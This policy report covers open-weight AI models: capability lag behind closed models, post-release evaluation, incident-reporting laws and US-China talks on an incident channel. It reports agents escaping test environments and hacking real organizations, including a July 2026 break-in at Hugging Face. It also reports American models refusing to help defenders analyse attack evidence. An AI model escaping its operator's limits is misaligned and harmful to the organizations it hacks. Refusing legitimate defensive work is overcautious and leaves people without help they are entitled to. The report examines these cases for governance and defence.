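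Filtering training data is awkward for international standards because only the developer can do it, and only before release. Foreign testers can check whether a model seems to lack knowledge of a subject, but they can't easily check what its developer removed, because cryptographic proof of how a large model was trained still takes far too much computing.

### How far open models trail closed ones

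The strongest open models are usually some months behind the strongest closed ones. The latest estimate for hacking ability, dated October 16, 2026, is six to seven months, according to the research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*. For general ability, Epoch AI estimated in May that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026. That equaled 8 points on its index of benchmark results, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

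In July, UK AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It tested them on several simulated networks and 70 short tasks, which ranged from work suited to a data analyst to work that takes ten years' experience in security. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. It got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it was released, but well behind the best closed American models. Epoch and UK AISI used different tests, so the change from "four to seven" months to "six to seven" doesn't mean that the gap has grown.

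These estimates could be wrong in either direction. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so the open models it tested may be slightly better than they looked. But closed models tend to be more reliable than open ones with similar scores, according to *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects. Unreliability may matter less to an attacker, who can retry until something works, than to an office worker. Open models are also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models that UK AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

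The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time to find and fix weaknesses, using the best closed models, before anyone can download a model of similar ability and remove its safeguards. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. With a lag of six or seven months, open models would have matched them in October or November. But the institute warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps.

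### Marginal risk and tests that go stale

A model's marginal risk, the danger it adds, depends on which existing resources it is compared with. An open model with good biology knowledge may add a lot of risk compared with a library and a search engine, but almost none if another open model already has the same knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss mainly with three other open models, because those couldn't be recalled either. On most biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The version of gpt-oss with extra biology training scored somewhat higher than the other models, beating a DeepSeek model by three to five points on the SecureBio tests. But the team hadn't given the other models the same training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They concluded that the release added little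 risk.

A developer can make that argument for every release in a long series. Suppose five companies each publish a model that scores four points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology. Each can truthfully say it added only four points, but together they have raised the score of the best public model by 20. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. In practice that would mean a fixed threshold that no open model should pass, however capable earlier models are. Governments would have to agree on where to set it, and a country whose companies are behind would have reason to want it low.

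Even a good evaluation goes out of date, because people connect the unchanged weights to better search tools, give the model longer to reason and combine it with other models. Casper and colleagues note that more reasoning time and a small amount of further training can lift a model well above its advertised abilities. Evaluators tested gpt-oss in August 2025 with the tools available then, and someone may since have built a better program around the same weights.

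An old model can also become less of a worry because newer open models do all the same things better. A government with limited staff would waste time by retesting every old model on schedule, but never retesting any would be risky.

### What NIST learned about monitoring

In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study of how organizations monitor AI systems in use. The study draws on 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held with companies, researchers and federal agencies, and it sorts monitoring into six kinds. The table applies these to the pharmacy chain in Kampala, with a guess at who could do each.

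| Kind of monitoring | What it would mean for the pharmacy's chatbot | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the dosage answers still correct? | The pharmacy or the firm in Nairobi |
| Operational | Is the service up, and does it respond quickly? | The host in Frankfurt |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the answers, or trust them too much? | The pharmacy |
| Security | Is anyone attacking or misusing the chatbot? | The host and the pharmacy |
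| Compliance | Does it follow health and privacy law and the model's license? | The pharmacy, the firm and the host |
| Large-scale impacts | Are medication errors rising across many pharmacies? | Health authorities |

The developer in Beijing isn't in the last column. It knows the most about the model and would be best able to correct the weights, but it would learn of a problem only if somebody told it.

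Workshop participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring, that companies had little incentive to share bad news, and that good monitoring was expensive. Logs are spread across many machines and may contain personal data that a company can't lawfully share. Rao and colleagues list the downstream effects of open-weight models as a separate barrier. One participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

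NIST AI 800-4 catalogs these problems without trying to solve them. Many of its entries are questions, such as who should monitor, who should fix the problems found, what should prompt a new evaluation and when evaluators can stop. It covers single AI systems and leaves out the spread of models through the economy. That was a sensible way to keep the study manageable, but the spread is a large part of the difficulty with open-weight models, because a hospital can monitor its own chatbot perfectly and learn nothing about other copies of the same model.

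### An evaluation after release, step by step

The experiments suggest how a laboratory could evaluate an open model already in use. For example, a government laboratory in Seoul might examine the Beijing developer's chatbot model six months after its release.

A laboratory testing an open-weight model first has to identify the exact version, because the same model name may cover the original weights, a corrected upload and dozens of compressed copies that behave a little differently. The laboratory computes a hash of the file, a short code that will almost certainly change if any number in the file does, so that a laboratory in another country can confirm it has the same one. It also records the software, prompts and tools it used, and how many attempts and tokens it allowed the model. UK AISI, for example, allowed five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.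 The same weights could look less capable with fewer attempts or tokens.

Next, the laboratory tests the model as released to see what ordinary users would get from it. This can be cheap. Ten runs through UK AISI's simulated company network would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 at its developer's prices. Then the laboratory weakens the safeguards and repeats the tests to see what a determined misuser could get. It has to state how much effort went into weakening them, because a model that gives no dangerous help after $500 of tampering may still give it after $1 million. Researchers have no agreed unit for this effort, and variously count steps, tokens or computing. The weakened copy should stay on secure machines, and OpenAI never released the one it made.

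The laboratory then tests a random sample of derivatives. If it finds a certain flaw in none of 200, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1.5 percent of all derivatives have it. In a family with 100,000 derivatives, such as Qwen, that could still mean about 1,500 flawed models. The laboratory should therefore also test the most downloaded derivatives and look for those whose makers advertise that they have removed the safeguards. There are thousands of such open text models, according to Casper and colleagues.

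Finding every model derived from an open-weight model is difficult because people don't have to name the parent model, though many do. Researchers can identify some parent models from the weights alone, but doing this for all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. The methods also don't yet handle models merged from several parents. Developers can hide an identifying mark in a model, but common changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make it undetectable.

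The laboratory should also ask hosts for data, since its own tests can't show how people use the model. The host in Frankfurt could report which version it runs, how many requests its filters block and whether it has seen organized misuse. It should send counts rather than conversations, because conversations can include private details, such as the illnesses a pharmacy's customers type in. Even if every host cooperated, the data would be incomplete, because people who want to do harm have good reason to run the model on their own machines.

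Finally, the laboratory decides when to test the model again. It should do so after a serious incident or when a derivative suddenly becomes popular. It could also run a small set of tasks whenever a major new tool comes out, and repeat the full evaluation if the scores rise sharply. Retesting on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, is a useful backstop because closed models have recently improved a lot in that time. The laboratory can stop when few people still use the model and newer open models can do everything it can.

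### What to do about a bad result

Suppose the laboratory finds something seriously wrong. Several responses are possible, and they reach different copies.

| Response | Who acts | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The laboratory, a government or the developer | Copies whose holders hear the warning and act on it | Holders who never hear it, or who like the flaw |
| Patched version | The developer | New downloads, and holders who switch | Old copies, and derivatives built on them |
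| Delisting | Download sites | Future downloads from those sites | Existing copies, other sites and private sharing |
| Limits at hosts | Hosts | Copies on those hosts' machines | Private machines and hosts that refuse |
| Defense of likely targets | Software makers, hospitals and others at risk | No copies, but it can block attacks that use any of them | Harm to anyone without the defense |

The right choice depends mostly on whether the people holding the model want the problem fixed. If the chatbot tells customers to double a dose of blood thinner, everyone in the chain wants it fixed. An advisory that reaches the firm in Nairobi would let it switch the chatbot off the same day. A patched version from the developer in Beijing would help later, once the firm had repeated its fine-tuning on the new weights and checked that the chatbot still worked. The hard part is finding the firm, because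 the developer has no list of who downloaded the model.

If testing shows that a model can help someone break into a hospital's computer systems, people who want to use it that way won't install a patch. They may even learn from an advisory which model to download, so the laboratory might privately warn the model's hosts and likely targets before it publishes anything.

Delisting makes a model harder to find, which would put off some casual users. But according to Casper and colleagues, download sites such as Hugging Face have struggled to identify and remove models that break their rules, and anyone with the weights can post them elsewhere under a new name. Limits at hosts are useful for the largest models, because these need expensive hardware that many people rent. A host can put filters back around the model, check who its customers are and cut off those who misuse it. These limits do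 very little for a small model that runs on a laptop.

A developer has far more choices before releasing a model's weights than after. It can let a limited group use the model, watch what they do with it and fix problems while it still holds the only copy. None of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' review reported doing this for safety. Governments could ask for such a trial period. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk, but it does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

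Developers can still fix the software that attackers use a model to target. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, was used to attack the web browser Firefox. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Recalling or patching the model would not dependably close the gap between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers, but shipping browser updates sooner would narrow it, whichever model the attacker used.

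Open models can help with this kind of defense. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article by The Next Web, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

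## What would a common incident report contain, and who would file it?

Hosts, hospitals and software makers can defend themselves against a bad model only if somebody tells them about it. People use "incident reporting" for several different activities, and a country can do one of them well while neglecting the rest. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an association of large AI developers, distinguished three of them at a NIST workshop in May 2026. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. It defines incident reporting as a formal notice, usually from a company to a designated authority within a set time, and incident response as containing the damage and recovering from it.

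Suppose the pharmacy chain in Kampala learns that its chatbot told a customer to double her dose of blood thinner, and that she is now in the hospital with internal bleeding. Switching the chatbot off is incident response, and notifying the Ugandan health authorities is incident reporting. Warning the firm in Manila that is about to build on the same weights is information sharing. A reporting law doesn't ensure that this warning happens, because an authority can receive a perfect report and tell nobody abroad.

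### The OECD's form

The closest thing to a common report is a form from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

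- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. If the customer in Kampala had asked a pharmacist and taken her normal dose, the chatbot's answer would have been a hazard, and the same form would cover it.

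Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible fields from four existing schemes, including a public database of AI harms and the OECD's own portal for product recalls. They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 others. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory.

| Mandatory field | What the pharmacy chain might enter |
|---|---|
| Title | Chatbot advised double dose of blood thinner |
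| Description | The customer's question, the answer and what happened next |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause, or contributing factor if a pharmacist should have checked the answer |
| Who is submitting the report | The chain's safety officer, with an email address |
| Supporting material | A screenshot of the conversation without the customer's name |
| Severity | Serious incident |
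| Type of harm | Physical |

A report could be complete by this standard without naming the model. The system's name and version, its developer, the date and the country are all optional, as is the usage rights field, where somebody could tick "open source/permissive". This makes sense for a form anyone may fill in, because few customers know which model is behind a help button. But the firm in Manila most needs to know which model was involved.

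Even a reporter who filled in all 29 fields would have trouble describing an open-weight model. The developer in Beijing, the firm in Nairobi that made the derivative, and the pharmacy chain would all go in a single box for organizations that "developed and/or deployed" the system, with nothing to show who did what. The form has no field for the parent model or the host, but Perset and colleagues allow other reporting schemes to make more fields mandatory. A version for open models could require the hash of the weights, the parent model, the host and any changes since the download, such as fine-tuning or the removal of filters. The form's optional box for steps to reproduce the incident would be especially useful, since a laboratory in Seoul could run the customer's question on the same weights.

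The four co-chairs of the expert group that wrote the framework included two American officials, one from NIST and one from the U.S. AI Safety Institute. China is not an OECD member, but a Chinese agency could still copy the form.

The larger difficulty is getting anyone to fill it in. When the framework came out, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor took its cases from prominent news outlets, so an overdose in Kampala would have appeared there only if one of them reported it. The OECD planned to let people submit incidents themselves. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes a mandatory, federally overseen repository of verified first-hand reports. It also suggests linking the reports to government registers of AI systems.

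### Who has to report by law

Several governments already require companies to report some AI incidents, but their laws differ on almost every point a common protocol would have to settle.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force since August 2025) | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days for a first report | No exemption at this level |
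| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (adopted) | Providers of systems for listed uses, such as hiring and policing | The same harms | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No exemption for high-risk uses |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Injury or death from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No exemption |
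| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours | No exemption |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules (in force since November 2025) | Operators of networks in China | Cyber incidents graded "relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of over a million people's personal data | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | No special rule; the duty falls on whoever runs the network |

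The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show they comply with the AI Act, has the most detailed reporting rules. A signatory has two days to make a first report about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. It then sends updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the matter. The code also expects signatories to look for incidents in news reports and research, and to make it easy for downstream companies and users to report to them. Both practices would suit open models well. But no Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025, and Meta had refused to sign. Developers who don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they aren't held to the code's timetable.

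The start date for the high-risk rules is less certain. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most of the listed uses.

The computing thresholds matter a good deal for Chinese models. Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train Qwen3-Max, judging by the comparison with Grok 4 that Luong cites. That is above the EU's threshold but only about a seventh of California's. A lab that uses scarce chips efficiently can therefore produce a widely used model without having to report incidents to California. California also requires reports of only a few kinds of incident. It defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the Kampala overdose would fall far short of that.

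China has no general law on AI incidents, but its 2023 rules for generative AI services require companies serving the Chinese public to report illegal content and users' illegal activity to the authorities. These rules and the cybersecurity rules give Beijing quick and fairly broad information about what happens on networks in China. Neither set of rules requires a developer to report incidents involving its weights abroad.

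None of these laws puts a general duty on a company that only hosts somebody else's model. The American and EU duties for general-purpose models fall on the developer. That is reasonable for closed models but poorly suited to open-weight models, because their developers get no logs from copies that other people run.

A multinational company can also owe reports on one event to several governments, as already happens in cybersecurity. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) quotes a U.S. government count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents to federal agencies. Of the 22 agencies with such requirements, three accept another agency's form. India requires reports within six hours. A 2022 U.S. law would require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to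 finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule putting the law into effect was still waiting for White House review on November 10.

Healey argues that governments will never harmonize their forms until they decide what they want the information for, because the purpose determines the deadline and the fields. This seems right for AI too. To warn other users of the same weights, an authority needs only the model's hash and one line about the fault, preferably within a day. A researcher looking for patterns needs to know the cause, but can wait months for it. A single form with a single deadline would serve one of them badly, so a short alert followed by a longer report, which the EU's code already provides for, is probably better.

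### The U.S. center's work on incidents

The White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to bring AI into the standards and equipment of incident response teams, and the workshop in May 2026 was an early step. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, opened the workshop with two categories, attacks on AI systems, such as stealing the weights or poisoning the training data, and harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of an AI system. The second category is defined much like the OECD's, except that NIST might count only harms to national security and public safety. One woman's overdose might then be too small to count, although the same flaw in thousands of pharmacies would be a public safety problem.

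More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report on the discussions in November. NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and to work on evidence collection and information sharing. It also wants to clarify the respective duties of developers, deployers and users. NIST lists Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face as a member of the workshop's panel on responsibility for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. An agent broke into Hugging Face's systems two months after the workshop.

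By October the center had been renamed and, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" (SI), the government's new term for AI, and introduces the "SI control incident". This is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become one. The practices include limiting an agent's access and keeping evidence, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also want developers to set up channels for receiving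 incident reports from outsiders.

The definition fits open-weight models less well than it fits a laboratory whose agent misbehaves in a test. If a criminal tells a derivative model to steal a hospital's records, the theft isn't a control incident, because the model followed an instruction. The agencies also exclude actions that result mainly from a deliberately planted backdoor, though the center has orders to look for backdoors in foreign models. Ordinary cybersecurity reporting may cover both cases. The Kampala chatbot wouldn't qualify either, because it gave a wrong answer without exceeding its limits. The agencies wrote mainly for companies that train and test agents, although the NSA (2026) encourages every organization that uses AI to adopt the practices.

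### Japan's framework

The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, focuses on what an organization can do once something goes wrong. It defines an AI incident as behavior that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what society or the organization will tolerate. This definition doesn't require harm, so it could include the dosage answer that the customer ignored. The threshold also depends on the organization, so two pharmacies with different levels of tolerance could classify the same answer differently.

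The institute asks how well an AI system's operator can observe what the system is doing (observability) and how well the operator can contain it (controllability). An operator that can contain a system but not observe it will tend to overreact, shutting everything down because it can't find the cause. The pharmacy chain is in roughly that position. It can switch the chatbot off in a minute but can't tell whether the error came from the base model, the Nairobi firm's fine-tuning or a compressed copy on the host's machines.

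The institute also recommends a bill of materials for AI systems, which lists the components of a product. If the Nairobi firm supplied one with its chatbot, the pharmacy could copy the name of the parent model into its report. Such a list takes little work to produce, and it would help more with open-weight incidents than most of the other items in the framework. The institute notes that staff often detect what looks like an ordinary cyberattack and only later find that it involves AI. A common protocol therefore has to let people add to a report after they file it.

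### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI technology broke into systems at Hugging Face. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all say some of their models escaped from test environments that summer and hacked real organizations or websites. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with American models, the models refused, probably because evidence of an attack looks a lot like instructions for one, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model.

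Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, had pointed out to the NIST workshop that AI can be a target in an incident or can strengthen either side. In the Hugging Face incident, AI was involved in both the attack and the response. NIST's existing guide to incident response doesn't assume that defenders use AI, so it has no advice for a response team whose model refuses to read the evidence. Developers of closed models could approve such teams in advance. A team that runs an open model itself needs no approval and can keep the evidence on its own machines.

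Hugging Face could easily have filled in the mandatory fields of the OECD form. It could have submitted the report as an affected party and ticked "direct cause". Naming the exact model would have been harder without OpenAI's help, because the victim of an attack can see its traffic but not the weights of the model used.

It is much less clear that any law on AI required a report. The agent's actions look like a control incident under the U.S. agencies' October guidance, but that guidance is voluntary and came three months later. OpenAI has signed the EU's code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it is debatable whether that exclusion covers a test that reaches somebody else's network. In California, a break-in that injures nobody has to be reported only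 if it causes a catastrophe, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law had not taken effect. If the agent had reached Europeans' personal data, Hugging Face might have had to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours, under rules that apply to companies in general.

The public learned of these break-ins anyway, which is some evidence that large companies will disclose embarrassing events without a clear duty to do so. The evidence is weak because, as Johnson reports, many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

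### An invented loss in Ohio

The Hugging Face case involved a large American developer that could be identified and questioned. An ordinary accident with an open model might go differently. Suppose a privately owned furniture wholesaler in Ohio rents an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent runs on a derivative of the Beijing developer's model. A two-person studio in Lisbon made the derivative, and the cloud company in Frankfurt hosts it. One weekend the agent misreads a batch of invoices and sends $600,000 to the wrong accounts, and the wholesaler never recovers most of it. The Beijing developer trained the original model with 8 × 10^24 operations, a little under the EU's threshold.

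The developer doesn't have to report to the EU, because the Act doesn't presume that a model of this size has systemic risk. Its model is also far too small for California's law, and the loss is far below $1 billion. China's cybersecurity rules don't apply to a payment error on a server in Germany.

The studio in Lisbon changed the model, but that doesn't normally make it the model's provider under the EU Act. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing used for the original training, and the studio used perhaps a thousandth. Paying invoices also isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

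Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, the Frankfurt host must give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. But nobody broke into the host's systems, and its service worked all weekend.

The wholesaler is the victim and the only party that knows about the loss. Publicly traded companies in the United States must disclose material cybersecurity incidents, but the wholesaler isn't publicly traded and didn't suffer such an incident. The pending federal rule would apply to critical infrastructure. The wholesaler will call its bank, its insurer and possibly the police, none of which has a particular reason to tell the host.

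So nobody has to file an AI incident report, even though an AI system lost a company $600,000. If the Beijing developer had trained its model with 2 × 10^25 operations, it would have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a large loss of money might count as serious harm to property. But the developer would first have to learn of the loss, and it is uncertain how far its duty extends to a derivative that somebody else made.

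Extending the developer's duty wouldn't fix this, because the wholesaler knows what went wrong and the host knows which weights were running. A workable report would have two parts. The wholesaler would describe the loss to an office in its own country, and the office would ask the host for the hash, the version and the settings. For a small firm, that might take half an hour. The office could then send the hash and a one-line description of the fault to its counterparts abroad and to the developer, and keep the wholesaler's name confidential.

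### Why anyone would report

All of these companies would have reasons to keep quiet. The host could lose customers, the studio could face a lawsuit, and the wholesaler would rather its suppliers didn't know. A government that wants reports it can't easily compel has to make reporting safe or useful for the person reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looked to nine safety-critical industries for lessons on topics including near misses, anonymity and the balance between mandatory and voluntary reporting.

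Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a confidential reporting system, which it soon handed over to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA removes names before adding reports to its database. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine or suspend them, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

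United's warning closely resembles an alert that reaches one user of a set of weights and not the others, so the case for copying NASA's system is strong, but its promise of leniency would be harder to copy. Pilots report partly because the FAA can punish them, and leniency motivates only people who fear a penalty. No regulator is likely to punish the host in Frankfurt for the error in Ohio. The host would worry about a lawsuit, so the useful protection would be a rule that nobody can use the report itself as evidence against the company that filed it. The victim could still sue over the loss and prove it by other means. People who misuse a model deliberately will not report themselves, whatever protection they are offered.

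Aviation also has a rule for accidents that involve several countries. Under the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation. It must notify the countries where the plane was registered, operated, designed and built, and these can send representatives. The stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. If the same rule applied to the Kampala case, Uganda would lead, China could send a representative as the country of design, and Kenya and Germany would also be involved. This would bring the developer into the investigation without requiring it to file the report.

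The rule has partly worked between the United States and China. In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. American investigators took part because the plane was made in the United States, and their laboratory in Washington helped download the cockpit voice recorder. But three years later China still had not published a full final report. Sharing evidence more readily than conclusions might be the most one can expect of the two countries on AI as well.

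Software security offers a closer parallel, since software can also be copied without limit. Since 1999 the American-funded CVE program has assigned standard ID numbers to publicly known software flaws, so that a bank in Lagos and a hospital in Osaka can tell that they have the same problem. Hundreds of organizations around the world, including Huawei, can assign the numbers. People who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and publish after an agreed period, often 90 days, so that the maker has time to fix it. An equivalent for open models could number each flaw and list the hashes of the affected weights. The private period would help less, because a corrected version doesn't replace the old copies. Another weakness is that CVE depends on a single government. Its funding almost lapsed in April 2025 before CISA extended the contract.

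FMF warns governments not to design information sharing so that it accidentally triggers a legal duty to report, and not to set deadlines too short for proper analysis. FMF has an interest in both points because it represents companies that would have to meet those duties, but the first is still a good one. If telling a competitor about a near-miss triggers a 72-hour reporting deadline, a company's lawyers will tell its engineers to say nothing. California has dealt with part of the confidentiality problem by exempting incident reports from its public records law.

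China's handling of the Log4Shell flaw is less encouraging. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, free software used in a huge number of programs. He reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as good practice requires, and defenders everywhere benefited. A month later China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

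Chinese rules require makers of network products to report vulnerabilities in them to a government ministry within two days. The rules also forbid passing unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. They cover hardware and software, but it isn't clear whether a flaw in a model's weights would count. If it did, a developer in Beijing would have to tell the ministry about a dangerous fault in its chatbot model within two days, and could not privately warn an organization hosting the model in Frankfurt.

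## What have the United States and China agreed about warning each other?

A developer in Beijing that cannot lawfully warn a host in Frankfurt can still tell its own government, which could pass the warning on. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for messages about AI incidents. As of early December, neither government had said publicly that the channel was working. Each government's published text on the AI agreement is three sentences long.

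### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, chaired them with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. The two sides reached no agreement, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. Its *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted a specialized channel on AI risks.

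That August, China indicated that there would be a second round. But the Geneva channel ended with the change of US president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. In late 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping did agree in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

President Trump took up the subject again when he visited Beijing in May 2026. On May 19 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

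At a meeting in Manhattan on September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The American negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, although that is the issue Beijing has most wanted to reopen. China's account of the meeting mentioned AI but not the proposal. Its commerce ministry later called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

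The AI talks had thus moved from the diplomats and security officials who handled them in 2024 to the officials who negotiate tariffs. These negotiators meet often, which helps, but a breakdown in the trade talks could now end the AI talks too.

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI), with the next exchange due "by November 2026". They also agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is nearly identical. However, it puts the next exchange "in November" and uses "AI" throughout, although the White House had announced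 that both leaders would use the new term. The difference in terms is harmless in a statement this short, but it would be more awkward in a definition of an incident.

On November 10, Bessent said at a dinner in New York that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue, as paraphrased in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026). He described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents, and talks on assessing advanced models before deployment and keeping humans in charge of them, according to *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026). The closest the official talks have come to shared evaluation is the governments' plan to exchange good practices for testing, reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes,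 2026).

Officials had discussed making AI cooperation one of the results of the next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the two-day APEC leaders' meeting. Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

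Bessent went further the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account mentions only human control in general. Neither account mentions the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

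### What the governments have left open

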